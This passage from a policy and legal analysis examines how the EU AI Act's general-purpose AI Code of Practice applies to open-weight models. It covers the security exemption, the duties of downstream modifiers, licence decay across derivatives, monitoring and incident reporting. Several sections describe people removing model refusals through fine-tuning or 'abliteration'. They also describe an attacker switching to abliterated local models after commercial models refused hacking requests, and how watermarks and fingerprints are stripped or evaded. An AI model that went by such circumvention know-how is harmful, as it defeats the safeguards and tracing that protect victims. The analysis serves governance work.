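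The security exemption is also easier to claim than similarly safe status, which a signatory has to justify in its Model Report. The Code has no equivalent requirement for the exemption, although Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a record of key decisions about risk and show it to the AI Office on request.

### How long closed models stay ahead

If a company never publishes its weights, how long Commitment 6 applies to its models depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If the best open model is three months behind, the developer of the leading closed model can expect its obligation for that model to end a little over three months after release.

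Raschka (2026) calculated roughly the same gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index of overall capability. Raschka matched each open-weight model to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows each day until a better open model appears. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

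The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5, in June. No public closed model reached 337 until Claude Fable 5.1, so Claude Fable 5 must score below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon and Anthropic have both signed the Code. If the overall score were enough to qualify a model for the exemption, Anthropic could have claimed it for Claude Fable 5 on 4 November, about five months after the model's release. Amazon could have claimed it for Ergo on the same day, nearly four weeks before publishing Ergo's weights.

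The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put GLM-5.3's score at 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. The comparison dates from October, before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

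In a July study, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but on longer attacks against simulated networks it matched a model almost seven months older. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had stayed broadly the same. On three new simulated networks, Kimi performed about as well as a closed model that Anthropic had released in June.

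The choice of test also matters outside cybersecurity. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. A signatory that wanted to end its security obligation early could therefore choose public benchmarks, on which open models look stronger.

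### Which model is "inferior"?

The Code doesn't define "inferior" or name a test. An overall score can hide large differences in the abilities that matter most for systemic risk. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the closed models on Raschka's index when its weights came out. Yet it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in the joint government evaluation, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that this was less than half the 76.2% average of leading American models. A closed model could have ranked slightly below Kimi K3 overall and still have been twice as good at building attacks.

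The best open-weight model overall may not be the best at hacking. On Moonshot's exploitation test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of tasks, more than the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Cyber capability also covers several skills. *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports Z.AI's figures showing that GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but worse than both at exploiting them. In AISI's July study, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks but did worse than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

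There are two plausible ways to read the exemption. The simpler one uses overall capability. In its favour, Samwald and colleagues wrote a detailed test for each separate risk into Appendix 2 and left it out of Commitment 6, which suggests that they wanted something easier to apply. The stricter reading requires the closed model to be weaker in every capability relevant to a systemic risk. If cᵢ(M) is the capability of closed model M that matters for risk i, there must be a single public model P for which

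cᵢ(M) < cᵢ(P) for every risk i.

Because the text refers to "at least one model", a signatory can't compare its model with one public model for biology and another for cyber offence.

### A weaker model with one dangerous ability

Suppose provider Y trained its model, which scored 60 overall in the example, for drug discovery. The model scores 75 on a test of dangerous biology, while X's public model scores 45. On the overall reading, Y can stop following Appendix 4, even though a thief would gain a biological capability that no public model offers. The exemption shouldn't cover Y's model, because the reason for the exemption doesn't apply to it. On the stricter reading, Y has to keep protecting the model.

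Better safeguards on open-weight models would make this problem more common. A publisher that filters dangerous biology out of its training data produces a public model that has a high overall score but contains little knowledge of the subject. On the simpler reading, every closed model with a lower overall score would then qualify for the exemption, including those trained on unfiltered data, and their developers could stop guarding the knowledge that the publisher had removed.

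The stricter reading also fits the purpose of Commitment 6 better. A provider can't secure a set of weights against people interested in biology while leaving them open to everyone else, so one dangerous ability is enough to justify protecting the whole model. Fewer models qualify under this reading, and companies have to run more tests to show that theirs do, but that burden seems modest for a company that already has the security measures in place.

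Even then, the exemption is broader than its rationale, which concerns only theft. It covers all of Appendix 4, including the measures against sabotage. An intruder who tampers with a widely used hosted model can harm its users whether or not a better model is available for download. The exemption also has no safety margin for errors in the benchmarks, and no transition period if further training makes a model more capable than the public one. A company that had dismantled its protections would have to rebuild them, and couldn't recover any copy stolen in the meantime.

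Other parts of the Code limit the effect of the exemption. Appendix 1.3.3 lists vulnerability to theft and poor infrastructure security among the sources of systemic risk, so an exempt signatory still has to consider them when it assesses its model. If it finds the resulting risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to deal with that risk before proceeding. Article 55(1)(d) contains no exemption for weaker models. Y would therefore be unwise to leave its own model unprotected just because someone else's model has a high overall score.

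## Who is responsible for modified copies?

Anyone who downloads a model can change it and upload the result, which may behave very differently from the version the provider tested. The Act does not specify when the person who made the change takes on a provider's duties for the new copy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a test based on the amount of computation used for the change. Most modifiers take on no such duties under this test, which leaves open how far the original provider is responsible for their copies.

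### The one-third rule

A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a difference is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of extra text takes more compute for a larger model.

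A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. For the largest models, this fallback is stricter than the ordinary rule. A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the fallback figure of 3.3 × 10^24. A provider that keeps its training compute secret could therefore make the duties apply to modifiers at a lower level of compute. But anyone who has the weights can count them, and then needs only a rough idea of how much text the provider used to estimate the training compute.

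If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, a modifier whose changes exceed the threshold has duties only for those changes. It must document what it altered and apply the copyright rules to the data it added. If the original carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties in Article 55. The guidelines do not limit those duties to the modification, which makes sense because nobody can judge whether a model is dangerous by examining only the last part of its training.

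Separate duties apply to finished products. Someone who turns a general-purpose system into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, even if the change took very little computation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that this status results from the new purpose, not the technical change, and that the rules for high-risk systems will apply from late 2027 or 2028. These rules cover the system and do not by themselves make its builder responsible for the model's systemic risk.

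### A small change with a large effect

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion weights on about 8.3 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, this takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.3 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 operations.

The threshold for modifiers is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To exceed it, someone would have to train the model on another 2.8 trillion tokens.

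Suppose someone fine-tunes the published weights with 10^21 operations. This is 0.01% of the original 10^25, and the modifier would need more than 3,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold. Yet 10^21 operations are enough to train this model on about 830 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million when they tried to teach their models the biology that had been filtered out of the training data, and removing refusals takes far less.

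Under the compute test, the person who removes the safeguards has none of a model provider's duties, so they don't have to evaluate the altered model, report incidents or tell the Commission that the model exists.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the guidelines do not specify whether one modifier's successive changes are added together, and advises modifiers to keep a running total. It is even less clear how to treat changes by different people. If four developers in turn each use a tenth of the original compute, the final model has had 40% more training compute, but no single developer has crossed the threshold.

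Someone who removes a model's refusals might count as a provider even if they use little compute, because compute is only an indicator. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, treats significant change as the core test and one-third of the original training compute as a rule of thumb. On that view, fine-tuning a model to answer requests for weapons advice could make someone a provider, since it may significantly change the systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. A hobbyist who stayed below the threshold and relied on the FAQ would have a good defence against being treated as a provider.

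A test of behaviour would catch more of these cases. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out two approaches. One measures how a model's capabilities or individual answers have changed, and the other uses proxies such as the compute and data used to modify it. The first would detect the removal of refusals, since the model answers requests it used to decline. But it would require someone to test both versions, whereas a modifier can estimate its compute before it starts.

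Even a better test would not cover the people most likely to cause harm. Only someone who places a model on the market, by supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, can be its provider. A criminal who fine-tunes a model for private use does not supply it to anyone, and so is not a provider, however much compute the fine-tuning uses.

### Whose development counts?

The duties in Article 55 last for the model's whole lifecycle. According to the European Commission, the lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. It includes everything the provider later does to the model, or has someone do on its behalf, even after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) concludes from this that further development by the original provider never creates a new model, and that the one-third rule applies only to downstream actors.

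The duties that apply to a modified model depend heavily on who modified it. Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. If this involved no new pre-training run, the guidelines treat the two as one model, and Z.AI's duties for GLM-5.2 extend to GLM-5.3. An unrelated company that did the same training on the downloaded weights, using less than a third of the original compute, would normally have had no model-provider duties.

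In a footnote, the Commission also calls control over the weights an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or a downstream actor has modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers, so the result may count as the provider's own development. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy controls the weights, and the change is theirs. Publishing the weights therefore moves a lot of fine-tuning out of the provider's part of the lifecycle.

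That does not settle who is responsible for the result. For changes made by others, the guidelines refer only to the one-third rule, which covers when a modifier becomes a provider but not what happens otherwise. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes the problem to the guidelines' lack of a clear definition of an AI model, which leaves it uncertain whether some modified models are regulated at all.

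### How far does the original provider answer?

Lawyers have given opposite answers. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible for compliance when a modification falls below the threshold at which the modifier becomes a provider, because neither the Act nor the guidelines assign that responsibility to anyone else. The firm says this is difficult in practice because the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed. It also suggests an exception for a licensee that markets the modified model under its own name.

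Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that whoever modifies a model should be responsible for the modification. They base this on recital 109, which says that the obligations "in the case of a modification or fine-tuning" should be limited to that change. This could mean that the original provider has limited duties for the change, or that whoever makes the change becomes a provider with limited duties. Hacker and Holweg prefer the second reading because the original provider often will not know about the fine-tuning. They give the example of an organisation that uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. If only original providers had duties, they argue, nobody would have to assess the much riskier model that results, because the original provider did not do the fine-tuning.

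Hacker and Holweg object persuasively to leaving a gap in responsibility, but the Commission's threshold leaves most of that gap open. They propose a test that combines compute with an assessment of the risks a change creates. This would cover some modifiers below the threshold, but it would work only if those modifiers could be identified and were willing to comply. Hacker and Holweg would also treat a company as a provider if it puts its own brand on a general-purpose model, but they accept that the company could avoid this by using a made-up name.

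A third reading fits the text better than either. The original provider must include foreseeable alterations when it assesses the risks of the model it releases, but it does not have to treat every altered copy as a separate model with its own evaluations and documents. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's use, without limiting this to unaltered copies. The guidelines also support this reading. In them, the European Commission justifies the one-third threshold by reasoning that, above it, the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk". This implies that the provider can often foresee the effects of smaller changes and should have included them in its assessment.

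The Code makes this reading hard for signatories to avoid. It requires safeguards and safety margins to account for tampering (Samwald et al.), so a signatory cannot call the removal of a model's refusals unforeseeable. A provider that has not signed would have little more success with that argument, because removing refusals is already common.

The table applies this reading to three changes to the model in the example.

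| Change to the published model | Share of original compute | Modifier's duties for the model | Original provider's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removes the refusals with 10^21 operations | 0.01% | None | Must have counted this before release |
| A biology company trains it heavily on its own data with 10^24 operations | 10% | Normally none | Must have counted this as far as it was reasonably foreseeable |
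| A developer retrains it with 4 × 10^24 operations | 40% | All the systemic-risk duties | Still answers for the risks of its own release, but need not have predicted the effect of the retraining |

Modifications of intermediate size are the hardest case. A company that uses 10% of the original training compute to train the model further on one subject could produce abilities that no test at release revealed, and the amount of compute is a poor guide to whether anyone could have foreseen them. If the company publishes its version, nobody has a clear duty to evaluate it. The original provider should reconsider its own assessment if it learns of the new version, but it can't make the company test that version.

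In the last case, the original provider keeps its duties. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* concludes that both the modifier and the original provider may need to comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* describes a transfer of obligations from the original provider to the modifier, which is accurate only for the modified version. The original provider is still responsible for the original weights, which remain on the market.

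### Cooperation and licences

In recital (e) of the Code, signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees and downstream modifiers on systemic risk, possibly through agreements to share information. A provider that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can put such an agreement in its terms of service. A publisher of weights can work with companies that openly adapt its model and give others a channel for reporting incidents. However, it may never learn who most of the modifiers are.

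*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) sets out duties that lawmakers could place on original developers, such as monitoring modifications, vetting the people who make them, and preventing fine-tuning above a certain amount of compute. Each of these requires control over access to the model. Another option in the paper would still work after the weights are published. The developer would specify how far a modification can go before it is likely to exceed the safety buffer. For example, a provider that has tested its model against retraining on 300 million tokens of biology could publish that figure. A company planning to use ten times as much would then know it was outside the tested range.

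Providers can also address modifications in the licence. Orrick recommends that they require licensees to report modifications promptly, supply documentation, allow audits, and pay any fines that result from their breach. The licence can forbid some kinds of fine-tuning, or state that a licensee who releases a modified model under its own name becomes the provider. Such a clause helps the two companies divide costs, but it can't change who the provider is under the Act.

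Terms like these may stop a licence from counting as free and open-source. The European Commission requires such a licence to let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely, although it accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights. But a provider of a model with systemic risk doesn't qualify for the Act's open-source exemption anyway, so it has little legal reason to avoid strict terms. The disadvantage is commercial, because developers may choose a competitor's model with fewer conditions.

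Even a strict licence works only on people who read it and have something to lose by breaking it. It might lead the biology company to test its version before publishing, but the person who removes refusals to plan an attack will ignore it.

### Do use restrictions survive copying?

A licence can influence honest developers only if they know about it. Many of them modify a model that someone else has already modified. Fine-tuning carries the model's abilities into the new weights, but the licence's restrictions are in a separate document, so each developer has to restate them for the next one.

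Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. They collected data on 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025, and used model pages and tags to reconstruct about 1.03 million links between models and their sources. They then searched the licences for ethical-use restrictions, such as bans on malware or surveillance. They found 1,916 original models with such restrictions, and 133,812 descendants within ten steps of them. Each step is one adaptation of a model, such as fine-tuning, merging or compressing it.

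The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.3 steps. Xu and colleagues also checked whether the public record showed which terms applied to each model. They counted a model as undecidable if its own licence information was missing, or if an ancestor's was missing or in conflict. Only 38% of models one step from the original passed this check. The figure moved above and below 50% over the next three steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because fewer than 20% of models pass from there on.

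The result at the first step matters more to a provider than the horizon. Most descendants are only a few steps from the original, and the record is already inadequate for 62% of the nearest ones.

Licence restrictions carry over better between software libraries than between models. Xu and colleagues traced packages in PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, starting from packages under a strict sharing licence. On a scale where that licence scores 1, the average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then mostly levelled off. Software packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas a fine-tuned model need not name its parent. The comparison is loose because the software measure records how strict a licence is, while the model measure records whether a restriction is visible.

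Xu and colleagues also simulated repairs. Making each model inherit its parents' terms did not move the horizon when the platform enforced the rule for fewer than half of the models with missing information. Many of these models have no ancestor with a clear licence, so they have nothing to inherit. Requiring every model to declare a licence worked better, moving the average horizon to 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%, though individual runs varied widely. Part of this gain is artificial, because the simulation labelled models with no clear ancestor as restricted without evidence of what their creators intended.

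The study covers one platform at one point in time, and it measures public evidence of licence restrictions, not their legal force. A restriction may be unenforceable even if it is visible, or may bind someone who has never seen it. The study also doesn't show how many people obey the restrictions they see, so it probably makes licences look like a more effective safeguard than they are.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examines 500 model cards (the descriptions published with models) and argues for using cards, acceptable-use policies and licences together. That would give the first modifier clearer information, but the second would still depend on the first to pass it on. Xu and colleagues favour records that stay with the model, such as cryptographic proof of which models it was derived from, or a register kept by the hosting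 platform, and accept that these methods are at an early stage. Until they work, a signatory that cites licence terms in its Model Report as a reason a risk is acceptable will have to explain how a developer two or three modifications later would learn of those terms.

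## How can a provider detect and report incidents it cannot see?

People can modify a model and share copies repeatedly without telling the company that trained the original. If a criminal uses one of these copies in an attack, the provider will learn of it only by searching for evidence or hearing from someone else. Article 55(1)(c) still requires the provider to keep track of serious incidents and report them. The Code divides this work between Measure 3.5, on post-market monitoring (gathering information about a model after it goes on the market), and Commitment 9, on serious incidents.

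### Monitoring copies on other people's machines

The purpose of monitoring is to find out whether a model's risks may have become unacceptable and whether its Model Report needs an update. Samwald and colleagues give eleven examples of methods. A signatory must take them into account, but does not have to use any particular one. (If it offers its own products built on the model, it must also monitor the model there.)

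| Method in Measure 3.5 | Works on downloaded copies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from end users | Partly | Users can write to the provider, but other people's software has no feedback button that reaches it |
| Reporting channels, including anonymous ones | Yes | Anyone who knows which model they are dealing with can use them |
| Incident reporting forms | Yes | Victims and investigators can fill them in |
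| Bug bounties (payments for finding faults) | Yes | Researchers can attack their own copies, including by fine-tuning |
| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | Yes | Anyone can test the model and its published modifications |
| Frequent dialogue with affected groups | Yes | A hospital can describe an attack even if it does not know who ran the model |
| Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Yes | This finds public activity but misses private use |
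| Supporting scientific study of the model | Yes | Researchers can examine the weights directly |
| Logging and analysing inputs and outputs, for instance with watermarks | Mostly no | Any logs stay on the user's machine, though some outputs may carry a watermark |
| Collecting information about breaches of use restrictions | Partly | The provider learns only of breaches that somebody reports or reveals |
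| Monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning | No | The user can see a copy's reasoning, and the provider cannot |

Seven of the methods still work, but most depend on someone outside the company noticing a problem, testing a copy or posting about it. The provider loses the two methods that would let it observe the model in use.

Companies that host their models have some of the same difficulties. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a CAISI report, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It cites research showing that developers do not know how people use their models unless the companies deploying them collect and share that information. It also describes the lack of a central body for reporting flaws and the different criteria used by incident databases. One workshop participant observed that incident monitoring depends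 heavily on news coverage. A provider that relies on such monitoring may therefore miss attacks that the press does not cover.

Software repositories are probably the most useful place for an open-weight provider to look. People who remove a model's refusals often advertise the result as "uncensored" or "abliterated" (meaning the refusals were disabled by editing the weights). The provider can download such a copy and repeat its pre-release tests to see whether the results exceed those in the provider's Model Report. Download counts roughly show how many people have the copy, but they miss privately shared files.

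Other companies may also run the model, or a modified version of it, on their own servers. These hosts have logs that the original provider lacks, but Rao and colleagues explain that logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. A provider could instead ask hosts for totals, such as how many accounts they closed for attempted hacking.

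The provider can also study misuse on any service it runs itself. At a meeting of the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to use this kind of analysis in post-market monitoring, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. For an open-weight model, the service's users are unrepresentative, because people who expect a provider to block them have good reason to run their own copy.

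### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden pattern in what a model writes. In one simple version, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into two halves, and the software that chooses each token slightly favours one half. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If a text has T tokens and g of them are from the favoured half, its score is

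z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

An unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 favoured tokens by chance. If a text contains 130, z is about 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked text in 10,000 would score that high. If someone then replaces half of the tokens at random, the text will contain about 115 favoured tokens and z will fall to 2.1, a score that roughly one unmarked text in 50 would match or exceed. Short texts are even harder to identify as watermarked. A command of 20 tokens with 13 favoured ones has the same proportion as the original text, but chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in eight.

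This watermark comes from the software that chooses the tokens, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave it out. A provider can instead train the weights to produce the watermark, but further training may weaken or erase it. Rao and colleagues cite warnings from other research that hostile users can easily remove watermarks from AI-generated text and that watermarks are too unreliable to establish accountability for AI agents.

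A fingerprint identifies the model itself. The provider can plant one by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, then send that prompt to a suspected copy. It can also compare the weights in a suspected file with its own, since a model's weights usually stay much closer to the original's after ordinary fine-tuning than to an unrelated model's.

| Method of identification | What an investigator needs | After ordinary fine-tuning | If someone tries to defeat it |
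|---|---|---|---|
| File hash, a short code calculated from the file | The file | Fails, because any change alters the code | Fails |
| Watermark added by software | A long enough output | Works only if the user keeps the watermarking software | Very easy to switch off |
| Watermark trained into the weights | A long enough output | May weaken or disappear | Further training or rewriting the text can remove it |
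| Planted fingerprint | A way to send prompts to the copy | Often survives, because the training data rarely resembles the secret prompt | An attacker who discovers the prompt can block it or train it away |
| Comparison of weights | The file | Usually survives | Heavy retraining can obscure the link, and a new model trained on the copy's answers has different weights |

Fingerprints are therefore more useful than watermarks for tracing modified copies, but only once someone has access to the copy. In a criminal case, the police or a security company examining the attacker's server is likely to have that access. A provider that wants to use a planted fingerprint has to add it before publishing the weights. It also needs to tell investigators whom to contact, since they may not know that a test exists.

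### How public weights help outside evaluators

Publishing the weights can meet part of the duty to let independent evaluators use the model. Measure 3.5 requires "adequate free access" to the most capable version on the market and to its chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Anyone who runs a copy can read its reasoning, so the provider does not need to set up a separate service to share it.

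The same measure also requires access to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. Evaluators could remove the refusals from the public copy themselves, but could not easily recreate a version trained on material the provider filtered out. A provider that keeps such a version must arrange secure access to it.

A university group may not be able to afford the servers needed to run a model with trillions of weights, even if the weights are free. The provider might then have to supply computing time to make the access "adequate".

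Evaluators who download a model also have no obligation to tell the provider what they find. When a signatory arranges access, it can ask evaluators to follow a disclosure procedure, which is usually allowed to delay publication by up to 30 business days. A researcher who downloads the weights independently hasn't agreed to this, so the provider may hear of a serious weakness at the same time as everyone else.

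### Who has found open-weight models in attacks?

In several cases from 2026, security companies detected the use of AI by studying the attackers or their victims. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a case investigated by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, open-source software that lets a model carry out tasks, and gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram.

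Unit 42 examined a session from 5 May. After its first attempt to break in failed, the agent searched for other known flaws and ranked them. Its attempts to exploit those flaws also failed, but the attacker exploited several by hand and stole data through one in Citrix networking equipment. Unit 42 judged that the campaign had limited impact and did not fully compromise any target. It published its findings on 30 July, almost three months after the session.

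Poireault does not specify whether the model ran on DeepSeek's servers or from downloaded weights, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek had any logs to search.

Local copies played a part in a case that the security company Acronis reported in November. Its *BOSSAI* describes a lone operator in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents to target hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services exposed medical and other personal data. Commercial models helped build the operator's infrastructure but refused to find or exploit flaws. Chinese open-source models offered commercially also refused. The operator then turned to abliterated models (altered to remove refusals) on local hardware, which were less effective. Acronis could examine the whole setup, but its summary does not name those local models.

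The refusals would have been a useful warning to a provider that hosted one of the models, because it could have seen someone repeatedly asking for help with hacking. It could not have seen what the operator did next with a local copy.

Evidence from the victim's computers is often less informative. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack on British schools. After a command failed, the attacker sent a new version within 40 to 101 seconds, regardless of how much had changed, which suggested that a model was rewriting the commands. But investigators at the security company Bitdefender could not reach the attacker's machine, so they could not tell which model it was or whether it ran locally. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports a similar problem in a study of Chinese state-affiliated hackers by the Taiwanese firm TeamT5.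 The firm found that DeepSeek's models were popular with hackers in China, but it could not always identify the model behind an attack.

A signatory should also pay attention to attacks that involve other companies' models. Under Measure 7.6, a serious incident or near miss with "a similar model" can be a reason to update its own Model Report. (A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not.)

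### What counts as a serious incident?

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to harm to life or health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, harm to fundamental rights, or harm to property or the environment.

The AI Act defines "serious incident" in terms of AI systems, while Article 55 applies the term to models. The difference matters little in a cyberattack, because the attacker's model and the software around it form a system. An attack can count as a serious incident even if the provider argues that a model that obeys a criminal is working normally, because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, and recital 115 includes incidents caused by the use of a model.

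The Code goes further than the Act by setting a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which are not on the Act's list of four harms. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so a signatory could argue that it need not report a breach that leads to none of those harms. That argument would rarely work if medical records were stolen, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

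The word "indirectly" matters most to a provider of open weights, because other people's decisions nearly always come between publication and harm. In the Unit 42 case, the agent's research identified flaws and a person then used them. If a theft of that kind were serious enough to meet the definition, the model would have contributed to it indirectly. But if a model only translated a ransom note after attackers had shut down a hospital, it did not lead to the shutdown. The Code does not specify where to draw the line, but it requires the resources a signatory devotes to an incident to reflect "the degree of involvement of their model", so a small role can justify a shorter investigation.

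A signatory cannot safely ignore an incident just because the copy involved was modified. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to make reporting easy for downstream modifiers, and Measure 9.2 calls for information about circumvented safeguards. Both provisions would make little sense if the reporting duty excluded incidents with modified copies. A modifier that has become a provider under the one-third rule must also report incidents itself.

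Official guidance is of limited help in defining a "serious incident". In September 2025, the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems under Article 73, but the draft expressly excludes reports under Article 55. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes the same exclusion.

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models. Its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template gives providers a standard way to report what they know, but it does not help them obtain the information. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal says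 it would expect a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

### The deadlines

Measure 9.3 gives a signatory between two and 15 days to send its initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
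| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, even if it already knew about the attack for weeks. The signatory does not need proof, since the measure also applies if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. The sensible reading is that the period starts once the suspicion becomes that strong, because otherwise a signatory could postpone its report indefinitely by waiting for certainty.

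The signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Resolving it requires corrective measures, and the final report is due within 60 days of resolution. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the signatory may combine them in one report, but the deadlines for the earliest incident still apply.

A provider that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline for reporting incidents. Article 55 requires it to report "without undue delay", and it could expect the AI Office to compare its timing with the Code's deadlines.

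### An attack on a hospital

The following invented example shows how the deadlines apply to a signatory that published its weights on 1 March 2027.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April | A stranger uploads a copy with the refusals removed. The provider finds it in a routine search and saves the file | None yet, because no incident has occurred |
| 3 May | Attackers use the modified copy to find and exploit a flaw in a hospital's software. They destroy patient records and the backups, and the emergency department closes | The clock has not started, because the provider does not know its model was involved |
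| 17 May | The provider's staff find an anonymous post claiming that the attackers used an uncensored version of the model | The provider should investigate, but one unsupported post is probably too weak to start the clock |
| 7 June | A security company finds the modified file on the attackers' server. The provider compares the weights and confirms the match | The clock starts |
| 9 June | | Initial report due |
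| 7 July and 4 August | | Intermediate reports due |
| 20 August | The provider completes its corrective measures | The incident counts as resolved |
| 19 October | | Final report due |

The initial report is due 37 days after the attack, even though the provider has only two days to write it. If the attackers had used the provider's own service, staff could have searched its logs as soon as they read about the hospital.

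The two-day deadline applies only if the disruption is "irreversible" and the hospital counts as critical infrastructure. If the hospital had restored everything from backups within a week, the provider might have argued that the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches applied instead. Using the two days to argue this would be unwise, because the provider can correct its report later. The reporting period could also have started earlier, with the anonymous post, if the post had contained details that only the attackers would know.

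### What could the provider put in its report?

Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information, and the initial report must cover the first seven, from the dates to the recommendations for authorities. The table shows what the provider in the hospital example could supply on 9 June.

| Item in Measure 9.2 | Could the provider fill it in? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Yes, at least approximately | The hospital, the authorities or press reports |
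| 2. Harm and victims | Yes, in outline | The hospital and the authorities |
| 3. Chain of events | Partly | The security company's findings, with gaps wherever the attackers left no trace |
| 4. Model involved | Yes | The provider's comparison of the weights |
| 5. Description of the evidence of the model's involvement | Partly | The recovered file and whatever else the security company shares |
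| 6. The provider's response | Yes | Its own decisions |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Yes | Its own analysis, for instance a warning about the modified copy |
| 8. Root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident | Mostly no | The attackers' server, if it kept records. The provider can show that someone had removed the refusals |
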